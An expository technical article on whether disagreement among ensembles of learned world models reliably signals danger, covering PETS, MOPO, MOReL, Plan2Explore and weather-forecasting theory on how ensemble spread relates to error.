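# When disagreement among learned world models can be trusted as a warning of danger

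## What does it mean for learned world models to disagree?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an agent's surroundings from the present state and an action. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs can use one to predict the results of actions before taking them. These predictions are sometimes wrong, and a single model gives little indication of when. A common remedy is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models of the same surroundings, and compare its members' predictions. The agent goes ahead with an action if the members predict much the same outcome, and treats the action as suspect if their predictions differ widely. The agent can measure this disagreement before it moves, using only computing time, which makes disagreement attractive as a warning of danger, but it is not obvious that the warning is reliable.

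### World models, rollouts and planners

In symbols, a world model is a function $f$ with learned parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. For a wheeled robot, the state might be its position, heading and speed. Many recent systems are latent world models, which predict in a compressed internal representation, usually learned from images. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a model has to capture whatever matters for prediction and control, but need not reproduce the world in full.

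To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its length is the horizon. Errors compound because a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

A planner is the component that searches over actions inside the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called PETS. It proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, runs rollouts for each, adds up the predicted reward, and draws further candidates close to those that scored well. The agent then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. PETS uses five networks and 20 simulated copies of the current state. In one version, each copy stays with the same network for the whole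 rollout, so differences between networks can be separated from the randomness within each. Chua and colleagues designed PETS to learn from few trials, not for safety, but the same method produces the disagreement that a safety rule would use.

### Why networks trained on the same data differ

The usual way to build the ensemble members comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* trained five networks of identical design on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made performance worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. PETS resamples anyway, but *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, still builds its ensemble from ten copies with different starting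 weights.

Networks with the same architecture and training data can disagree because finite data leave many settings of the weights that fit equally well, and the random starting weights influence which of these settings training reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy but often gave different labels to the same picture. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, which is why an ensemble needs separate runs.

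For very wide networks there is an explicit account of where the differences survive. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained network as its random starting function $f_0$ plus a correction learned from the data:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\,\bigl(Y - f_0(X)\bigr)$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and their correct outputs, and $Q(x)$ contains the weight of each training example in the prediction at $x$. At a training input, $Q$ puts all the weight on that example, so the starting function $f_0$ cancels and every member gives the correct output whatever its start. Away from the data, the correction no longer cancels $f_0(x)$ exactly, and what remains of the random start differs from member to member. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates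 this with 80 trained networks, whose curves nearly coincide at the training points and spread apart elsewhere. In real networks, which are narrower than the formula requires, $Q$ also varies with the start, and this is another source of disagreement.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, applied the idea to world models. Where the agent has explored well, the models have enough data to reach similar predictions, and they should also agree about similar states nearby. In unexplored regions, they have no data to make them agree. Pathak and colleagues used this to make agents curious, by rewarding them for actions on which five models disagreed. *InDRiVE* (2025) does much the same for a driving agent. A safety rule instead penalizes disagreement, so that the agent stays where the models agree.

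Disagreement seems to reflect how much data a region has relative to how much is needed to learn it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses a related method that keeps a probability distribution over a network's weights. On a toy curve, uncertainty about the weights was highest where examples were few. On a simulated system with 7,500 recorded transitions, it peaked at a boundary where the motion changes abruptly and is hard to learn, rather than in the region with the least data.

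*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) raises a deeper objection. It studies a simplified stand-in for neural networks, in which only the last layer learns and the model is large enough to memorise its data. In this setting, the variance among ensemble members equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide version of it. The variance therefore measures how much the prediction would change with a bigger model, which in general has no standard statistical interpretation as uncertainty. The picture above still holds, because all the models fit the training points exactly and so the difference is zero there too. But away from the data, there is no guarantee that the disagreement is the right size.

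### Spread and its parts

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and member $m$ predicts $\mu_m$ for some quantity, such as where the robot stops. The ensemble mean and the spread are

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m \qquad\qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2}$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the ensemble members' predictions. Error is the distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the actual outcome, $|y-\bar{\mu}|$. The agent can compute spread before it acts, but learns the error only afterwards. Danger, a third quantity, is the chance that the action leads to a harmful outcome, such as a collision.

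Members often predict a variance $\sigma_m^2$ along with the mean, to allow for noise. The variance of the whole ensemble's prediction then splits in two:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the surroundings, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. More data could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic term is the square of the spread, except that it divides by $M$ instead of $M-1$.

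Spread among the members' predictions leaves out noise by design. If a floor is wet on a random half of all days and a robot cannot sense it, every member will learn the average stopping distance given enough data. The members will then agree on a prediction that is wrong every day. Pathak and colleagues saw leaving out noise as an advantage, because it keeps a curious agent from getting stuck watching something random. But an agent trying to avoid collisions has to account for that noise, so it also needs the aleatoric term.

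The two labels also promise more than they deliver. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the split depends on how one models the ensemble. Keep the members separate, and their disagreement counts as epistemic; merge them into one averaged distribution, and the same variation counts as aleatoric. More important for safety is what the epistemic term omits. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

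- the type of model may be unable to represent the truth
- training may pull the fit systematically away from the best available one
- another sample of data would have given another model
- another random start would have given another model
- the situations met in use may differ from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift

A standard deep ensemble varies only the random start. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers some reassurance, because in its classification experiments the random start contributed more to disagreement than the choice of data sample did. But the paper's theory assumes that the type of model can represent the truth, and its comparison covers only those two sources.

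Distribution shift is the source of disagreement that a safety rule most needs to catch, and ensembles respond to it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then showed them letters. The ensemble was more uncertain about the letters, and its uncertainty increased as they added members. But the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Models can therefore fail to disagree at all about an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

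### From spread to error, and from error to danger

Using disagreement as a warning takes two inferences. The first is that a large spread in the models' predictions means the prediction is probably far off. The second is that a prediction that is far off means the action may do harm. An agent that goes ahead whenever the models agree also assumes that a small spread means a small error and that a small error means the action is safe.

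A simple example shows how each can fail. A robot drives towards a barrier 2.0 m ahead and must stop before reaching it. It has five world models and is considering two ways of braking.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted stops (m) | 1.60, 1.65, 1.70, 1.75, 1.80 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 1.70 m | 1.2 m |
| Spread | about 0.08 m | about 0.47 m |
| Outcome | stops at 2.1 m on a wet floor | safe in every prediction |

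Suppose the robot rejects any action with a spread above 0.2 m. It accepts A because the rule treats a small spread as a sign of a small error, and it hits the barrier. The error is 0.40 m, five times the spread, because all five models were trained on dry floors and a wet floor gives much the same sensor readings. This is called a missed alarm, meaning that the rule raises no alarm and the action does harm.

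The same rule rejects B, although even the most pessimistic member predicts that the robot will stop 0.2 m short of the barrier. If one of the five predictions is roughly right, B would do no harm and the rejection is a false alarm. The step from spread to error may still hold here. If the robot stopped at 0.7 m, the error would be 0.5 m, more than for A, but the only consequence would be that it stopped early. The step from error to danger fails, because whether an error matters depends on its direction and on how much room the robot has.

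Adjusting the threshold doesn't help. The dangerous action, A, has the smaller spread, so any limit low enough to reject it, below 0.08 m, also rejects B. Judging each action by its most pessimistic member doesn't help either, because that prediction is 1.8 m for both. The example is deliberately awkward and doesn't show how often such cases arise. Measuring that requires comparing many predictions with their outcomes.

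Weather forecasters have measured the relation between model disagreement and error more than anyone else. Weather services have run ensembles of forecasts for over thirty years and check them daily against the actual weather. Their records show how the spread, or disagreement among the forecasts, compares with the error, including cases where the two don't match. No comparable record exists for robots. The main limit of the comparison is that a forecasting model's mistakes don't affect which weather occurs. A planner picks the action whose predicted result looks best, so its model's mistakes help determine which predictions the agent relies on.

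## How do planning agents act on disagreement?

An agent with an ensemble of world models needs a rule for choosing one action from several predictions. Four designs from 2018 and 2020 introduced rules that later work still adapts. PETS averages over the members' predictions. MOPO reduces the agent's reward where predictions are uncertain, MOReL ends a rollout where the members disagree, and Plan2Explore sends the agent towards disagreement so that it can learn. A measure of disagreement that is good enough for one of these rules may be useless for another.

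### Averaging over the members

PETS does the least with spread. It runs its simulated copies of the present state, called particles, through the networks and draws each particle's next state from the distribution that a network predicts. Besides the version in which a particle keeps its network, there is one that picks a network at random for every step. The score of a candidate action sequence is the reward summed over the rollout and averaged over the $P$ particles:

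$$\text{score}(a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}) = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} r(s^p_\tau, a_\tau)$$

This score does not penalise disagreement. In the example of the robot and the barrier, suppose the reward is the distance covered in metres, or −10 for a collision. Ignoring noise, PETS scores each action at its ensemble mean, 1.70 for A and 1.2 for B, and picks A. B's much larger spread does not lower its score, because every member predicts a safe stop. If one member had predicted that A would stop at 2.1 m, past the barrier, instead of 1.80 m, A's score would have fallen to −0.66 and PETS would have picked B. So spread affects the choice only when it puts some particles in a region where the reward changes sharply. For PETS to weigh a hazard correctly, the share of particles that reach it has to match the real chance of reaching it.

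On half-cheetah, a simulated running body, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as a strong competitor without a world model. But this is weak evidence that disagreement makes a good warning. Chua and colleagues compared several ways of carrying uncertainty through a rollout, including one that ignored it and followed only the mean prediction, and the choice made little difference. The type of model mattered more. Ensembles of networks that also predict noise did best on every task except the simplest, and a single network that didn't predict noise did worst. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better predictions, and less from how the planner handled disagreement.

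MOPO also uses that kind of ensemble, and the 2026 survey by Zidan and colleagues still presents PETS as a practical remedy for single networks that are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The obstacle, according to the survey, is that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. This is a serious problem for world models with billions of parameters.

### Charging the agent for uncertainty

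PETS collects new data as it runs, and these data eventually expose its model's errors. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions in the real environment. It trains a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) on rollouts inside the world model. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy learns to go there, and no new data correct the prediction.

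Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward $r$ in these rollouts with a penalised one:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about the outcome of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty costs. The argument for this penalty starts from an exact identity. Let $\eta_M(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the real world, meaning its total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and let $\eta_{\hat M}(\pi)$ be its return in the learned model. Then

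$$\eta_{\hat M}(\pi) - \eta_M(\pi) = \gamma\,\bar{\mathbb{E}}\,[G(s,a)]$$

$G(s,a)$ is the difference in expected future reward between the next state that the model predicts and the next state that really follows. The bar marks a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy meets inside the model. Nobody can compute $G$, because it depends on the real world. But if rewards are bounded, $|G|$ is at most a constant $c$ times the distance $d$ between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. Now assume that $u$ is never smaller than this distance:

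$$u(s,a) \;\ge\; d\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

$\hat T$ and $T$ are the learned and the true dynamics. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, it follows that

$$\eta_M(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar{\mathbb{E}}\,[\,r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)\,]$$

The penalised return is then a lower bound on the real one, and a policy that scores well under the penalty must do at least that well in reality. Yu and colleagues derive a further guarantee for the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return:

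$$\eta_M(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\,\{\eta_M(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\}$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. The model should be fairly accurate along the paths of the policy that made the recordings, so $\epsilon_u$ should be small for that policy. The new policy should then do about as well as the old one, or better.

The assumption about $u$ has to hold for every state and action, including those far from the recordings, where the policy may go and there are no data to check the assumption against. If $u$ is too small in one such place, the lower bound no longer holds for policies that go there.

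The weight $\lambda$ matters as much as $u$. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn or follow a paved path. The model predicts a higher reward for the lawn, but its members disagree more about where the robot will end up. Take the spread as $u$:

| | Predicted reward | Spread (m) | Penalised reward, λ = 5 | Penalised reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Path | 7 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

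At a weight of 5 the robot crosses the lawn, and at 10 it takes the path. The choice flips at 7.5, which is the difference in reward, 3, divided by the difference in spread, 0.4. Suppose the ensemble is underdispersed and every spread is half its proper size. The lawn still has the larger spread, but at a weight of 10 it now scores 7.5 against the path's 6.5, so the robot crosses the lawn. Doubling the weight $\lambda$ would correct this. If the spread were too small on lawns but correct on paths, no single weight would penalize both correctly.

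With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound gives a weight of $\lambda = 0.99/(1-0.99) = 99$. At that weight, a distance of only 0.01 between the predicted and the true distribution would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tuned $\lambda$. For most of their benchmark tasks, they tried 1 and 5, each with two rollout lengths, and reported the best-performing combination.

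### What MOPO measures in practice

Since the true model error is unknown, Yu and colleagues replaced $u$ with the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state. They acknowledged that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". Each member predicts its own standard deviation to account for noise, so the estimator doesn't measure disagreement, and five members that confidently predict five different outcomes would produce a small penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in methods of this kind as typically ensemble disagreement, which fits many later versions better than the original. Chua and colleagues had also warned that the variance a network predicts can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, which are the inputs for which MOPO needs it.

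The paper tests disagreement as an alternative, measured as the largest distance between any member's prediction and the ensemble mean. The table gives average returns on two tasks that require leaving the recorded behaviour: making half-cheetah jump after training it only to run, and making a four-legged "ant" run at an angle of 30° to its recorded direction.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
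|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 3,819 | not available |
| None | −981 | 19 |

On these tasks, using some penalty is clearly far better than using none, and a penalty based on disagreement provides most of the benefit. But on a standard half-cheetah dataset, the return was about 6,400 with either penalty or with none. It is harder to tell whether either penalty estimates the error accurately. On the jumping task, a penalty equal to the true error scored slightly lower than MOPO's substitute, so a high return doesn't show that a penalty tracks the error well. The method also became less effective further from its data. The ant still did well at 45°, but it only matched the average return in the recordings at 60° and failed at 90°.

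Another result from the same paper fits badly with the guarantee. One dataset for a one-legged hopping body mixes recordings of an expert with recordings of a mediocre policy. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, imitating the recordings scored 111.9, MOPO without its penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO with the penalty scored 23.7. This shouldn't happen if the assumption about $u$ holds, the recorded behaviour carries little uncertainty, and the policy is fully trained. At least one of these conditions must have failed, though the score doesn't identify which. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

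Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this a breakdown between theory and practice, and note that it has led to various competing penalties with little comparison between them. They favour the standard deviation of the whole ensemble's prediction, which combines the aleatoric and epistemic terms. The penalised reward is still used, including for real robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025).

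A penalty on the predicted state has another drawback, which better estimates of $u$ wouldn't cure. It charges the same for a given amount of uncertainty whether or not the uncertain quantity matters to the task. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their method draws possible next states from all the members and gives more weight to those with low expected future reward. One version counts only the worst 10% of outcomes. In a simplified case with normally distributed predictions, the value of the next state has variance

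$$K^2(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2)$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the noise, $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement among members, and $K$ measures how steeply future reward changes with the state. Disagreement about something that makes no difference to the reward has $K = 0$ and costs nothing. This brings the calculation closer to danger, provided that the reward reflects the harm. But it still needs both terms to be the right size, because a worst 10% drawn from predictions that are too narrow won't include the accident.

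### Stopping where the members disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off on disagreement instead of a graded penalty, dividing all state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, which has a very low reward and no exit. A policy trained in this pessimistic version of the model learns to avoid unknown pairs.

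In the theory, a pair counts as known only if someone can guarantee that the model's error there is at most $\alpha$, measured as a distance between distributions. Leaving aside errors about where the agent starts, the return in the pessimistic model can then exceed the real return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This is a demanding condition. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198, while all possible returns lie between −100 and 100. Caution has a price too, because a good policy loses more in the pessimistic model the sooner it has to pass through unknown territory.

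The practical version replaces the guarantee with disagreement. Four networks predict the next state, and the pair is unknown if the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold:

$$\max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert \;>\; \mu_d + \beta\,\sigma_d$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of this disagreement over the recorded data, and $\beta$ is a tunable number. At $\beta = 0$, the rule halts wherever disagreement is above its average on the recordings. The largest $\beta$ allowed sets the threshold at the highest disagreement in the recordings. The threshold therefore reflects how much disagreement is normal on the recorded data, but not how much error goes with that disagreement, which the theory requires. In the braking example, the largest gap between two members is 0.2 m for action A and 1.2 m for action B. Any threshold between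 these values halts B but allows A, which reaches the barrier.

In tests on four simulated bodies, the rule still behaved much as the theory predicts. The return in the pessimistic model followed the real return during training and never exceeded it by much. However, Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in the real environment (here, the simulator), and Yu and colleagues chose theirs by final performance. Someone who wants the warning because trials are dangerous can't tune $\beta$ or $\lambda$ this way.

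On 12 standard datasets, MOReL, which halts when uncertainty is high, averaged 64.4 on the same scale, while MOPO, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, averaged 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight hopper and walker datasets and lower on all four half-cheetah datasets. The methods also differ in how they train the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the halting rule. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. Where one bad step can do lasting damage, this looks more like a drawback, because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of uncertainty.

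Halting also remains in current use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its own rule for cutting off rollouts is equivalent to MOReL's construction, with a reward of zero after the stop. A reward of zero deters only an agent that expects to earn more than zero by continuing. If every step has a negative reward, stopping becomes attractive, which is a good reason to set the final reward below the lowest reward in the dataset, as MOReL does.

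MOPO and MOReL use uncertainty only while training the policy. The finished policy runs without the ensemble, so unfamiliar situations trigger no warning. A safety filter checks each proposed action as the agent runs, so it has to compute the spread of the ensemble's predictions each time and compare it with a limit.

### Seeking disagreement

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that learns about its surroundings before it is given a task. Like the curious agents of Pathak and colleagues, it is rewarded for disagreement. The agent receives only images and has a latent world model. Five small networks, trained alongside this model, each predict the compressed representation of the next image. The reward, $D$, is the variance of the five predictions, which is the square of the spread. The agent trains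 a policy inside the world model to reach states with high $D$, follows that policy in the environment, adds what it observes to the data, and retrains all the models. The reward then falls in the places it has visited, so it explores elsewhere. The five networks add little computation because they share the large model that produces their inputs.

The justification comes from information theory. The agent should go where the next observation $h$ would reveal most about the correct model parameters $w$. This expected gain is the total uncertainty about $h$ minus the part that would remain if $w$ were known:

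$$I(h;w\mid s,a) = H(h\mid s,a) - H(h\mid w,s,a)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The subtracted term is the aleatoric uncertainty, so the gain is the epistemic part. Sekar and colleagues give every member the same fixed variance, which makes the subtracted term constant. The gain then grows as the members' predictions move apart, and the variance $D$ of those predictions is a convenient proxy for it.

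After exploring without any task, the agent could learn to stand, walk or run inside its world model, and in many cases it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout. This is useful evidence that disagreement points to places where the agent has something to learn. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) still lists the method among the main ways for a robot to explore with a world model.

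Errors in disagreement also do much less harm when an agent uses it to explore than when it uses it to avoid danger. If Plan2Explore follows high disagreement to a place that the model already predicts well, it loses some time, and the new data may reduce the disagreement. An agent that avoids disagreement never visits such a place, so it never discovers that the alarm was false. When disagreement is too low, an exploring agent misses a chance to learn, but a cautious agent takes an action it should have avoided. Each round of retraining also changes the disagreement, so an agent that keeps learning can't assume that an earlier threshold still separates the same situations.

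### What each design needs from spread

Multiplying every spread by the same constant leaves Plan2Explore's behaviour unchanged, because the same policy still earns the most. It mainly needs the spreads to be in the right order, but it adds them up over many steps, so badly distorted proportions could still mislead it. MOReL can also tolerate a wrong scale if someone resets the threshold to match. The other two designs use the size of the uncertainty directly in their calculations. The table lists what each design would need if the agent relied on spread to stay safe, with spread used as MOPO's $u$.

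| Design | How it uses spread | Main need | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | Averages reward over particles from different members | Correct scale, including noise | Too few particles reach a hazard, and its cost hardly affects the score |
| MOPO | Subtracts λ times the uncertainty from the reward | Correct scale: at least the true error everywhere for the bound, and in steady proportion to it for one λ to work | The agent accepts actions whose uncertainty is underpriced |
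| MOReL | Ends the rollout above a limit | A correct threshold, with harmful errors above it | Rollouts continue through errors on which the members agree |
| Plan2Explore | Rewards the agent for reaching it | Correct ranking | The agent spends time where there is little to learn |

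## How well would a perfect ensemble's spread predict its error?

The natural way to check an ensemble's spread is to compare it with the error across many predictions. The results are easy to misread, because even a perfect ensemble's spread predicts individual errors poorly. Forecasters therefore calculate the score a perfect ensemble would get and compare real ensembles with it.

### An ensemble the truth could belong to

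Weather services usually build an ensemble by running a forecasting model many times from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. The ensemble is statistically perfect if the actual weather behaves like one more member. For example, if someone mixed the observed temperature in with a perfect ensemble's fifty forecast temperatures every day, a person who saw only these lists could not pick out the real one more often than by chance.

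Statisticians call this exchangeability: the joint distribution of the outcome $Y$ and the members $X_1,\dots,X_M$ stays the same in whatever order one lists them. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give three conditions that it imposes on averages and variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_i]=\mathbb{E}[Y]\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_i)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,Y)$$

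Over many days, each member of a perfect ensemble must have the same average and variability as the real weather, and two members must resemble each other exactly as much as either resembles it. An ensemble can meet these three conditions without being accurate. For example, fifty temperatures picked at random from past records for the date would meet them all but be nearly useless as a forecast.

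For a perfect ensemble, the average size of the error follows from the spread. On a given day, let the members and the outcome be independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome misses the centre of that distribution by $\sigma^2$ on average, in squared terms. The ensemble mean, an average of $M$ draws, misses it by $\sigma^2/M$. The two misses are independent, so their squares add:

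$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar\mu)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

The last step holds because $s^2$, with its divisor of $M-1$, equals $\sigma^2$ on average. Leith used this reasoning in 1974, and Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that exchangeability is enough for the result. With five members the factor is 1.2, so the typical error should be about 1.1 times the spread. With fifty, the error and the spread are nearly equal. If one divides by $M$ instead, as in the epistemic term, the error of five perfect members is about 1.22 times the spread. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, advises correcting for ensemble size at 20 members or fewer, which covers almost every ensemble of world models. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a learned weather model, includes the correction in its ratio of spread to error.

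World models' mean predictions leave out noise, as in the wet floor example, so outcomes vary more than the members' predictions do. If the members are otherwise perfect and the noise has variance $\sigma_A^2$, the expected squared error is $(1+1/M)\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]+\sigma_A^2$. A fair test either includes this noise term or draws each member's prediction from its full distribution, as PETS does with its particles.

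An imperfect ensemble can also satisfy the relation. Dirkson and Buehner show that the gap between corrected spread and error, both squared, has the expected value

$$-(\Delta\mu)^2+\Delta\sigma^2-2\,\Delta\Sigma$$

where the three terms measure how far the ensemble violates the conditions on the mean, the variance and the covariance. The violations can cancel. In one of their simulations, the members had a long-run variance of 0.6 and the truth had a variance of 1, yet spread and error agreed almost exactly. Whenever the ensemble mean was far from normal, the truth lay among the most extreme members, and the ensemble gave extreme events too low a probability. A robot with this fault could have the right average spread and still underestimate its longest skids.

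### One error is one draw

Spread measures the width of a distribution, and each error is a single draw from it, so a wide distribution often produces a small error by chance. Suppose a perfect ensemble with many members has twice the spread for one action as for another, and the errors follow normal distributions centred on zero. The action with the larger spread will still have the smaller error about 30% of the time. With ten times the spread, this happens about 6% of the time. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* entry likewise explains that the correlation between spread and error may be low even in a perfect model, because spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case.

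Houtekamer worked out how low in 1993, in *Global and local skill forecasts*. Assume an ensemble large enough to measure the day's true spread $\sigma$ exactly. The error is then $|e|=\sigma|z|$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the average of $z^2$ is 1. Over many days this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,|e|)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)\qquad\quad \mathrm{Var}(|e|)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2$$

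The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. It simplifies to

$$\rho^2=\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(1-g)}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,g}\qquad\text{with}\qquad g=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The ratio $g$ is 1 if the spread never changes and approaches 0 if it varies enormously. Houtekamer assumed that the logarithm of the spread varies normally from day to day with standard deviation $b$. In that case $g=e^{-b^2}$ and

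$$\rho^2=\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,(1-e^{-b^2})}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-b^2}}$$

So the correlation depends entirely on how much the spread varies. Small ensembles do worse, because a handful of draws measures $\sigma$ imprecisely. For normal draws, the squared correlation becomes

$$\rho_M^2=\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,c^2(1-g)^2}{(1-c^2g)\,(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}g)}$$

where $c$ is the average measured spread as a fraction of the true one, 0.94 for five members.

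| $b$ | Range of true spread on two days in three | Correlation, many members | Correlation, five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | within a factor of 1.2 of the typical value | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | within a factor of 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | within a factor of 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | within a factor of 2.7 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| very large | no practical limit | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, put $b$ at 0.3 to 0.5 for typical weather ensembles, so a perfect ensemble with many members would have a spread-error correlation between 0.36 and 0.53. They also list more than a dozen studies, with various measures of spread and error, in which correlations were generally below 0.6 to 0.7. The highest possible correlation depends on the measures used, and falls from 0.80 to $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, if one correlates the variance with the squared error.

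### Spread is most informative at the extremes

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, tested this reasoning on operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. If the theory is right, spread should track error best where spread varies most from day to day, and they found that it tended to do so. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* reports that the forecasts covered only two winters, so the researchers also ran a much simpler model of the atmosphere over 21 winters. Three-day spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and the eastern Atlantic. The accompanying map highlights values of $b$ above 0.28, where the formula gives a maximum correlation of at least 0.34, so even there a modest correlation would not be a sign of a fault.

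Whitaker and Loughe also concluded that spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small. When spread is near its average, the best guess for the error is roughly the average error, which a forecaster already knows from past records without running an ensemble. They warn that establishing what counts as extreme at a given place takes a large sample.

Grimit and Mass measured the effect by simulating 10,000 forecasts from a perfect ensemble of 50 members, with $b$ at 0.5. On a standard score for probability forecasts, the ensemble's predicted distribution improved on the record of all past errors by only 6% overall, with the largest gains when spread was very high or very low. Leutbecher calculated that knowing each day's spread perfectly, instead of only its long-run average, improved the same score by less than 4%, even when the variance ranged from almost nothing to twice its mean.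 A forecast made less than two hours later, without this knowledge, would score as well. On another score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily, the gain was equivalent to about seven hours.

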